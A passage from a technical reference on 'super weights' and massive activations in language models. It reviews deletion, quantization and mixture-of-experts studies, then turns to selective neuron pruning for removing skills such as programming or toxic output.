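To see why one term can dominate, suppose the neurons have the following activations on the first token. The numbers are invented, but neuron 7003's are roughly the right size.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight into entry 3968 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7002 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
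| 7003 | −500 | −2 | 1,000 |
| 7004 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All others together | | | 0.3 |

The block writes 1,000.81 to entry 3968. If we set the weight of −2 to zero, the block writes 0.81. If we instead delete neuron 7004's weight, which is more than twice as large, the block writes 1,000.31. A large weight has little effect if its neuron is nearly inactive, so a search for the largest weights can miss the one with the largest effect.

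Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B reduced the super activation by 75%, so the single product in the example accounts for most of the spike, but not all of it.

### Deleting the weight

Yu and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity on two collections of text and with seven "zero-shot" tests, which include no worked examples. For comparison, they kept the super weight and deleted 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, including some larger than the super weight. In another run, they deleted the super weight but restored the super activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears.

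| Llama-7B | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11 |
| Super weight deleted | 1,211.11 | 763.65 | 35.14 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22 |
| Super weight deleted, super activation restored | 720.57 | 476.23 | 50.09 |

Random guessing would score around 30% on average, so deleting one weight removed most of the ability the tests measure. The effect was strongest on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage without being given options, and its score fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. On SciQ, a set of science questions with four options, the damaged model still scored 39.4%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

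The last row of the table shows the effect of restoring the super activation after removing the super weight. This recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight does not work only through that activation. The weight multiplies neuron 7003's activation on every token, but the product is enormous only where the neuron spikes. Some of the remaining damage probably comes from losing the smaller amounts that the weight adds on other tokens. A text can also contain more than one massive activation, as Llama 2 7B shows, so restoring only one might leave part of the damage in place.

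Even 43% may be too high. With the super activation restored, the reported accuracies on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the intact model's to the second decimal, while those on the other five are far lower than the intact model's. The matching figures could be a copying error in the paper. On the other five tests alone, restoring the super activation recovers 31% of the lost accuracy. The share is even smaller when measured by the natural logarithm of perplexity, where restoring the activation undoes only about 10% of the increase on either collection of text.

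Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Sun, Chen and colleagues' result that fixing massive activations at their mean does no harm. Their model still had its super weight, so all the other tokens received their usual input from it. Putting the spike back into a model without the super weight doesn't restore that input.

Yu and colleagues also tried enlarging super weights by factors of up to 3. The best factor raised average accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B and by 0.10 points or less in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral 7B. They picked the factor that scored best on the same tests, so gains this small could be due to chance.

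### How the spike forms

The source of the spike is clearest in Llama 2 7B. Its super weight is in layer 1, at row 2533 and column 7890, and entry 2533 is one of the two where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studies why models pay so much attention to the first token, also reports neuron 7890 and entry 2533.

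That study starts from the fact that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token has only itself to draw on. Later tokens average information from several tokens, which evens out the differences between them. The first token therefore reaches the feed-forward block with a more extreme vector. Neuron 7890 has exceptionally large input weights and responds strongly to that vector, while staying almost inactive on later tokens. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the super weight, which feeds into entry 2533. The super weight therefore produces the spike only in combination with the rest of the neuron.

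Almost any token can produce massive activations if it comes first in a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 of the 32,000 produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can produce them later in a text because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

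The gate in the feed-forward block makes the spike larger. In a gated block, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. If the gate is open and both numbers double, the activation becomes four times as large. A moderately unusual input can therefore produce an extreme activation, which the super weight then multiplies.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the function that opens and closes the gate leaves its input almost unchanged on these tokens. But in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this approximately true in only one of six models. They traced the spike to a single entry in the feed-forward block's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is entry 894, which had a value of 8.8 on the first token of one random text, while every other entry was below 2.

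To test this, they fed the block random numbers. The output contained massive activations when the largest number was in entry 894, but not when it was in entry 0 or entry 1742. They also calculated from the weights that neuron 1417 supplies nearly all of the block's output when entry 894 is very large. Yu and colleagues, who studied different models, also found that a single neuron causes the spike.

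In some models, the spike forms in more than one step. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found one layer responsible in each model family they examined, but in Qwen3-4B the rescaling step before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector, and the block then enlarges it much more. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. Such models may have no single weight to find.

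### What the spike does to later layers

The spike stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the values the middle layers add to these entries are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding a value of similar size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second-to-last layer.

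In between, the spike affects the model mainly through normalization, the rescaling step before each block. Normalization divides a token's vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,500 and the rest equal to 0.2. The root mean square is about 39, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others become about 0.005. The information that distinguished this token from others has almost vanished. Since the spike always has nearly the same size and position, the later blocks receive almost the same vector for the first token in every text.

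Many attention heads use this constant vector. They give most of their attention to the first token, even when it has no bearing on what comes next, a pattern called an attention sink. One explanation, which Li, Jiang and colleagues describe, is that a head's attention must add up to 100%, so it has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the tokens with massive activations contribute almost the same vector to the attention output at every position, so the sink acts as a constant added to that output.

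A model that has learned to rely on the spike breaks when someone removes it, but a transformer can also learn to work without one. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra, learnable constant in each attention head, and it performed as well as the ordinary version without developing massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model with an additional normalization step after each block. Its largest activation was 520 instead of 3,818, its perplexity was slightly better (9.8 instead of 10.1), and it had almost as many attention sinks.

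The attention sinks persisted after the super weight was deleted, although Yu and colleagues had expected them to disappear. One possible reason is that a quarter of the spike survived in Llama-7B. Normalization removes differences in overall size, so a smaller spike might still be enough to make the first token stand out. The model collapses even though it still has its attention sinks, so something other than their loss must cause the collapse.

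### Stopwords

Yu and colleagues propose that the super activation lowers the probability of stopwords, very common words and punctuation marks such as "the" and the comma. They compared Llama-7B's predictions with and without its super weight on 500 passages from LAMBADA. Without the weight, the average probability of "the" doubled, that of the full stop rose fivefold, and that of the comma rose tenfold. Words with more specific meanings became much less likely. The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B and OLMo-7B.

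In one example, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

It's unclear whether the super activation's role is to suppress stopwords. A model that can no longer use the context should fall back on common words, because they are its best guess, so the rise in stopwords may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The late layers also cancel the spike before the model makes its prediction, at least in the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, so any effect on stopwords would have to come through what the middle layers do with the spike. Graphcore's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary by outside researchers, notes that the paper leaves the effect partly unexplained.

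### Where the super weights are

Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of the super weights they found, all of which are in down projections. Layers are numbered from zero, and where a row of the table lists several numbers, every combination gives the coordinates of a super weight.

| Model | Layer | Row (entry of the residual stream) | Column (neuron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
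| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 5633 | 12817, 17439 |
| Llama-30B | 10 | 5633 | 14386 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | 269 | 7467 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 269 | 8275 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 | 269 | 453 |
| OLMo-7B | 24 | 269 | 2300 |
| Phi-3 mini | 2 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 |
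| Phi-3 mini | 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 2723 |

The models in the table have between one and six super weights each. In each Llama and OLMo model with more than one, the super weights belong to different neurons but all write to the same entry of the residual stream. Phi-3 mini's six super weights belong to only two neurons, which both write to the same three entries. Most of the super weights in the table are in early layers, where Yu and colleagues say they always lie, but OLMo-7B also has one in layer 24 of 32.

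The super weights' coordinates match earlier work on massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found these activations in entry 2533 of Llama 2 7B, entry 4743 of Llama 2 13B and entry 2070 of Mistral 7B, and they first appeared in the same layers as the super weights. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to move its super weights, since the chat version of Llama 2 7B and the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B have them at the same coordinates as the originals.

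These are all fairly small models from a few families, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports other models in which deleting the largest weights has no effect. No one knows how training gives a single weight so much influence. Apple, where most of Yu's co-authors work, lists this among the open questions.

### Why quantization has to spare them

Super weights matter in model compression because rounding can damage them and they make rounding less accurate for the other values. Yu and colleagues deal with both problems by handling the extreme value separately. For activations, they replace the super activation with the median, round all the values to 8 bits, and put the original super activation back. For weights, they cap the largest values, round everything to 4 bits, and restore the super weight at full precision.

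In Llama-7B, simple rounding of weights and activations to 8 bits increased perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.68 to 5.83. Leaving the super activation unrounded reduced this to 5.74. SmoothQuant, an established method that rescales many activations and needs sample data, reached 5.71. Leaving the super activation unrounded helped less in Mistral 7B, where it undid only 14% of the increase on the same text.

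Other compression methods protected super weights before anyone had identified them. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights at 16 bits, and Yu and colleagues found that these always included the super weights. AWQ, which enlarges important weights before rounding so that they lose less precision, multiplied the super weight in Llama-7B by 12.

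## How general super weights are, and whether they hold knowledge

Yu and colleagues found super weights in fairly small models from a few families. Someone who plans to delete weights from a different model needs to know whether that model also has super weights, and whether deleting them would remove any knowledge.

### Repeating the deletion

In July 2026, three researchers at Amazon Web Services repeated the deletions in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set the super weights in five models to zero, using coordinates from Yu and colleagues, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each.

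| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before (%) | ARC-Easy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |

Perplexity collapsed in all five. The researchers credit Yu and colleagues with the coordinates for Llama 3 8B too, although the table in the Yu paper doesn't include it.

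OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet unusually, it kept about three-quarters of its ARC-Easy margin above chance. This is possible because the researchers calculate the model's perplexity on each of the four options and count the option with the lowest as its answer. A model that can't write a sentence can therefore still score well if the right option stays slightly more probable than the others. The researchers attribute the small loss in accuracy to OLMo-7B's size, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large and fell to chance. A more likely reason is that the researchers zeroed only two of OLMo-7B's four published super weights.

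They also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt, which Yu and colleagues had tested less thoroughly. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 and noted which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so on every passage, and the next most consistent did so on only 63%. The nine are spread over layers 1 to 12, whereas Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1. At least seven of the nine are therefore not on that list, and they may be harmless to delete. The study reports deletions only for the two listed weights.

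### Searching by size

The Amazon researchers had no super weight coordinates for five more models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections instead. Perplexity barely changed in any of the models, and no accuracy score changed by more than half a percentage point. They conclude that the damage from deleting super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because a search by size can fail even in a model that has super weights, as had already happened with Llama-7B. The researchers partly concede this in an appendix, where they write that a search by activation spikes may find critical positions that their search missed.

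Other studies did find critical parts in most of the same models. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation spikes to find four super weights in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B. All four are output weights of neuron 1417, which Mao and colleagues had separately identified as the source of the spike. After a targeted deletion, the model answered a simple equation with repeated fragments of words, while a random deletion left its answer unchanged. The published evidence is a sample answer, not a benchmark score, and its labels don't show whether the researchers deleted the four weights or the whole neuron.

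Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used another search method in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They drastically increased perplexity by disabling four activations in Llama 3.2 1B, four in Llama 3.2 3B and eleven in Qwen2.5 1.5B, all instruction-tuned versions. They also broke a model that DeepSeek had built from Llama 3.1 8B. Together, these tests cover four of the five models or close relatives of them.

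The remaining model, Gemma 2 9B, might be a real exception, because Google designed it to normalize each block's output as well as its input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that adding output normalization makes activation spikes much smaller. Someone would have to run the activation search on Gemma 2 9B to find out whether it is an exception.

### Training only the important weights

The rest of the Amazon study is about whether a developer can adapt a model by training only its most important weights. This would also be attractive for unlearning, since changing a few weights sounds less likely to cause damage elsewhere.

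The usual way to adapt a model cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

ΔW = (α/r) × B × A

Here B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide matrix with r rows, and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, an unrestricted correction would have about 4.2 million numbers to train. With r = 8, B and A together have 32,768. LoRA can still change every weight in the matrix, but not independently of one another. For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Changing the 1 in B to 2 turns the whole first row into (6, 8).

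The researchers trained OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions in several ways and tested it on 2,376 others.

| Part trained | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 |
| The 100 largest weights | 100 | 25.30 |
| The 4,096 largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| The 4,096 largest weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59 |
| 4,096 random weights in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18 |
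| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88 |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.3 million | 68.77 |

Training the largest weights reduced the model's accuracy to chance, and the same happened with OLMo-7B. The loss on the training questions fell, while perplexity on other text rose sharply.

The paper calls these weights super weights, but it is inconsistent about how the researchers chose them. They chose the largest weights according to the methods description and the results table, but used Yu and colleagues' coordinates according to the limitations section. The coordinates can't account for most of the weights, because Yu and colleagues list two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, and the smallest experiment trained 100. At least 96 of every 100 were therefore chosen only for their size, and selecting by size had found nothing in five other models. The experiments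 are evidence that training only a model's largest weights breaks it, but they hardly test super weights in the original sense.

Why it breaks is uncertain. The researchers propose a feedback loop, which they don't claim to have proven, in which a large weight causes a large activation, which causes a large update to the weight. Large weights also often belong to neurons with extreme activations, and this alone may be enough to explain it. Changing one of a neuron's output weights by 0.02 shifts the residual stream by 10 if the neuron's activation is −500, but by only 0.01 if the activation is 0.5.

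The ranking of the methods that worked is less certain than the collapse. The score for training random positions comes from a single run in one model. The 66.88% for LoRA on attention also comes from a single run, and ten further runs with different seeds averaged 62.90%, below the score for random positions. In OLMo-7B, a single LoRA run reached 77.3%, but ten runs averaged 66.05%, below the 73.3% the model scored without training.

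### Repairing a model after the deletion

In an informal experiment on OLMo-1B, a researcher working alone on a laptop tested whether a model can recover from losing a super weight. The researcher zeroed one of the model's two published super weights, at row 1764 and column 1710 in layer 1. Perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884. Given a prompt that said Paris is in France and then began to say where Tokyo is, the damaged model wrote that Tokyo is in the ocean and then repeated itself.

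The researcher then froze all the weights and trained one new vector to add to row 1764 of the damaged matrix. Through the weights in this row, all 8,192 neurons in the layer write to entry 1764 of the residual stream. Training took 400 small steps on about 400 Wikipedia passages and moved the damaged model's predictions towards those of the intact one. Perplexity fell to 25.2, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan. The damage had raised the average loss from 2.86 to 7.97 nats, and the new vector lowered it to 3.23, undoing about 93% of the increase.

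The patch did more than restore the missing number. It pointed in a very different direction from the original row, with a cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction). When the researcher kept only the patch's 16 largest entries, the model got much worse again. Other neurons could apparently write to entry 1764 instead. However, the experiment covered only one deletion and one training run, and the researcher didn't report whether the spike returned or whether a patch to some other row would have worked as well.

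Even so, the result shows that deleting the super weight suppressed a fact without removing it. The intact model served as the teacher, so some facts could in principle have come from it, but the damaged model is very unlikely to have learned where Tokyo is from 400 passages. That fact must have survived in the weights the researcher had left alone.

### Super experts

Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. In these models, a feed-forward block consists of many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Su and colleagues wanted to know whether the spikes in such models come from many experts together or from particular ones.

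In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts had largest outputs of 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached only 63.5. Su and colleagues call an expert a super expert if its largest output is in the top 0.5%, is more than a tenth of the highest in the model, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form. The layer condition excludes some experts in the final layer that also produce large outputs. Deleting three of those only raised perplexity from 8.70 to 8.71.

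The table shows the effects of disabling the super experts. The average covers nine tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must solve in writing.

| Model | Super experts | Average accuracy (%) | GSM8K (%) | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 37.8 → 9.8 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
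| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 57.3 → 24.3 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

Disabling equally many random experts changed the averages by less than 0.2 points, even when the random experts came from the same layers.

The effect was much worse in models that reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 75.6% on five difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming. Removing ten super experts reduced this to 1.8%, and on mathematics problems the model repeated words until it reached the length limit. Yet its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which would seem normal for most models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose sharply while the multiple-choice score largely held, so either measure alone may not reveal that a model is broken.

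Three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 14 million weights, far more than a single weight. Su and colleagues therefore traced the spikes further, to one weight in each of the three experts. All three weights write to entry 940 of the residual stream. Deleting these weights left the model repeating one short phrase, though here too the evidence is a sample answer.

It isn't clear how many mixture-of-experts models have super weights in this stricter sense. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a blog post by the AI company Ceramic, reports spikes in every mixture-of-experts model tested, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text when the candidate weights were zeroed. In the others, the spikes persisted, so the search may have missed their source. The post attributes the difference to how each developer trained the router to spread work among the experts, but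 nobody has tested this explanation.

The damage may also work differently in different models. Disabling the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B removed about 90% of the attention that heads normally give to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In Yu and colleagues' models, attention sinks remained after the super weights were removed.

### Critical neurons

Qin and colleagues ran the broadest search so far, on 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to a 30-token text 100 times and ranked what they call neurons by how much the noise changed their activations. Then they set the activations to zero one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

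The paper uses "neuron" differently from the rest of this reference, where the word means a hidden unit. Most of the paper's neurons are in the down projection, so they appear to be single entries of its output, such as the one that carries the super activation. Setting such an entry to zero has the same effect as deleting a whole row of weights. The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion weights, so its headline ratio of three in a billion is hard to compare with other work.

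Most of the models needed between three and 13 of these deletions. In Llama 3.3 70B, seven deletions raised perplexity on WikiText-103 from 5.41 to 3.9 million. Qwen2.5 32B was the most robust, with perplexity reaching only 101 after 45 deletions. Three models of about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks after losing their critical neurons. Two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, where guessing would score above zero, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

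Models worked almost normally as the first few activations were set to zero, then suddenly collapsed when the last one in the set was. Qin and colleagues report that masking a critical neuron on its own usually had little effect, as would be expected if the neurons can substitute for one another. In Llama-7B, by contrast, removing one weight is enough to cause collapse.

Qin and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by activation size and by gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each activation would alter the loss. In three large models, masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen in either way did far less damage than masking the three to seven that their own method found.

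None of these groups deleted weights from a model released in 2026, but spikes do appear in fairly recent models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the spike in Qwen3 8B and 14B to a single feed-forward block, and *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports very large activations in Qwen3-VL-4B, which also processes images. A spike shows where to look for a super weight, but only deleting the weight can confirm it. Only the developers of the strongest closed models could run that test on them.

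### Whether super weights hold knowledge

No study covered here has shown that a super weight holds a particular fact or skill. Showing this would require a double dissociation, in which deleting one weight impairs one subject but not another, and deleting a different weight does the reverse. The experiments instead found that deleting super weights caused general collapse.

There are three partial exceptions. Su and colleagues emphasise that mathematics suffered most from the loss of super experts. Scores on GSM8K, a maths test, lost 53–74% of their original value, while the average across all nine tests lost 22–27%. But GSM8K was also the only one of the nine that required a long written solution. Most of the others were multiple-choice, so a model could still get some answers right by guessing. Programming scores fell to zero in the reasoning models as well. These results are consistent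 with the models losing the ability to write at length on any subject.

They also suggest that super weights help a model recognise where a text ends. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into simpler features, on Llama 3.2 1B. The ten features most closely linked to the super weights' neuron responded strongly to the marker for the end of a text. They propose that a model without super weights can't tell when to stop, which would explain the endless repetition. But Wesel found that the deletion made Qwen3 more likely to end its message, often immediately. Spikes also tend to form on tokens that, like the marker, carry no content of their own, so the features may reflect the spike rather than any knowledge about endings.

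The last suggestion, from the repair experiment, is that the super weight served a concept of marine life. The researcher guessed this because the predictions that changed most after the deletion were for words such as "lobster", "crab" and "North Sea". The choice of text may explain this instead, since the validation text of WikiText-2 opens with an article about the European lobster, and a sample from its beginning would contain these words.

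There are also general reasons to doubt that a super weight stores facts. The spike it produces is nearly the same for every text, so it can't carry information to later layers about which fact the current text calls for. A 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 values, too few to encode a body of knowledge. And super weights stay at the same coordinates when developers train a model to follow instructions or to reason, even though such training changes what the model can do.

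This makes super weights bad targets for unlearning, even though deleting one would produce an excellent forget score. The deletion is also easy to reverse. Anyone with an intact copy of the model could restore the weight, and in the repair experiment, training one row on a laptop undid most of the damage.

### Sparing them during a deletion

The practical rule is to find the super weights first and exclude them from deletion. This barely limits knowledge removal, because there are only a few super weights and none is known to hold the target knowledge.

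A search for super weights should use activation spikes rather than weight size. One prompt may be too few, since Wesel found spikes that appeared with the original demonstration prompt but disappeared in the average over 100 varied prompts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the search has to cover each expert separately. The experimenter should then zero the candidates one at a time and together, in case they can substitute for one another.

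A method that selects weights for deletion won't necessarily avoid super weights. If it scores each weight by how much deleting it harms performance on the forget set, a super weight will rank near the top, because deleting it harms performance on everything. Comparing this harm with the harm on a retain set helps only if the method estimates both well, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that gradients can badly underestimate the harm. Explicitly excluding super weights is safer.

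A method that deletes whole neurons has to exclude any neuron that contains a super weight. Zeroing all the output weights of neuron 7003 in Llama-7B would delete the super weight, and zeroing the neuron's input weights would stop the activation that the super weight multiplies. After the deletion, the developer can rerun the same prompts and check that the spike has the same size and position as before. Even if it does, the developer should measure perplexity and have the model write some long answers, because DeepSeek-R1 lost the ability to reason with little sign of it in its perplexity.

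## Removing a skill by deleting neurons

Deleting a super weight damages everything a model does. To remove a single skill, a developer has to find weights that matter for that skill and for little else. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried a simple method they call selective pruning. They measured how active each neuron was on text that uses the skill and on other text, then deleted the neurons that were most active on the first relative to the second. They mainly targeted computer programming because it is a powerful skill, has good datasets, and poses little risk in a research setting.

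### Scoring a neuron on two kinds of text

Most feed-forward neurons have an activation at or near zero on most tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore took zero as a neuron's resting value and measured importance by how far its activations depart from zero. They tried four measures. For a neuron with activations z on N tokens, these are:

- Frequency: the share of tokens with z > 0
- Mean absolute activation: (1/N) Σ |z|
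- Root mean square: √((1/N) Σ z²)
- Standard deviation: √((1/N) Σ (z − z̄)²), where z̄ is the neuron's mean activation

For a neuron with activations of 4, 0, 2 and 0 on four tokens, the measures give 0.5, 1.5, 2.24 and 1.66. Root mean square gives extra weight to rare, large activations, and standard deviation ignores any constant part of the activation.

The score divides a neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set:

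Score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero when a neuron never activates on the retain set. Here are three invented neurons, scored by mean absolute activation with ε = 0.01.

| Neuron | Activations on code | Activations on prose | Mean absolute, code | Mean absolute, prose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 13.6 |
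| E | 6, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| F | 0, 0, 0.2, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

To remove programming, we would delete D first, then E, and keep F as long as possible. Standard deviation instead puts E first, with a score of 71 against 9 for D, because E's activation never varies on prose. But deleting E would remove a constant 5 that later layers receive on every prose token. Mean absolute activation avoids this mistake, and in the experiments it was the most reliable measure across feed-forward and attention neurons.

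The score compares a neuron only with itself. It shows where the neuron is active but not whether the model needs it. Lesion studies of other networks found that a neuron's activity is a poor guide to how much the network needs it.

### Deleting two per cent at a time

The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the model on both sets of text and score every feed-forward neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots used a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions.
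2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their input weights, output weights and biases to zero.
3. Run the damaged model on both sets again, calculate new scores, and repeat.

After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons are left. Each round scores the neurons again because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of a deleted part. In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, deleting the same number of neurons all at once worked about as well for small cuts. For large cuts with this method, accuracy on code oddly rose again as more neurons were deleted.

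Pochinkov and Schoots ran the loop on language models from four families, the largest with just under seven billion weights. The forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without its GitHub portion. Accuracy means the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

In OPT-6.7B, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When pruning stopped earlier, at a 5% loss on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. A 64-fold increase in perplexity on code came with a twofold increase on general text. The pruning was clearly selective, but the side effects were large. Doubling perplexity adds 0.69 nats to the loss, about 14 times the limit Proud and Fram set for their own removal of programming ability two years later. Pochinkov and Schoots ran everything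 on a single consumer graphics card and offered their results as a low-compute baseline for others to beat.

Removing toxic comments required much smaller deletions. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons reduced the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. Each figure comes from 1,000 continuations of the same short prompt, so it is weak evidence about other prompts.

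In the same experiment on Llama 2 7B, one round of deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero and MMLU only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of the same size, MMLU fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots blamed the deletion of "critical neurons" in the feed-forward blocks and suspected that these were very active neurons that interact with normalization. That description fits neuron 7890 in layer 1, which contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues later found in this model.

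Nobody has checked whether the second round deleted that neuron, but differences in text length alone could have given it a high score. The neuron spikes only once or twice per text, so the spike raises its average activation more in short texts than in long ones. If the toxic comments were shorter than the civil ones, the neuron would have looked specialised for toxicity.

### Which neurons and which skills separate

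For each pruning method, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap across all 50 rounds between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

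Feed-forward neurons were the better target in three of the models, while Pythia showed no real difference. Pochinkov and Schoots note that Pythia was trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. They had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because it encourages neurons to learn overlapping functions. Their results suggest the opposite, but the four model families also differ in their training data and other details. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in dropout.

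Pruning whole attention heads worked worst. Pochinkov and Schoots compared heads with neurons using a different accuracy measure, which skips the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's ten most likely. On this measure, the gap in OPT-1.3B was 15.1 points for heads, 37.6 for single attention neurons and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons. A head contains many neurons, so deleting it also deletes neurons the model uses on the retain set.

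How easily a skill can be separated depends on which other skills the model has to keep. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from prose, as one would expect, since programming languages share many conventions. In image models, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried an even harder case in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, using selective pruning to separate Python from school mathematics in four models of 2 to 70 billion weights. They could remove mathematics and keep Python, but when they tried the reverse, the output became nonsense after they had deleted just 0.01% of the neurons. They attribute this to neurons that serve both skills. But shared neurons should have caused trouble in both directions, and in Llama 2 7B, one of the four models, 0.01% is only about 35 neurons.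 The output could also have collapsed because one of the deleted neurons contained a super weight.

Successful pruning doesn't show exactly what the model has lost. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether theirs removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like a program. Next-token accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Turning neurons down instead of off

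A neuron that responds to two subjects is a poor candidate for deletion, because deleting it would affect both. Li, Sun and Weng had GPT-4 sort the tokens that activated two neurons in Gemma 2B, and each neuron responded to both programming keywords and numbers. Their method, Neuron Adjust, keeps such neurons and changes an activation only when it looks typical of the unwanted skill.

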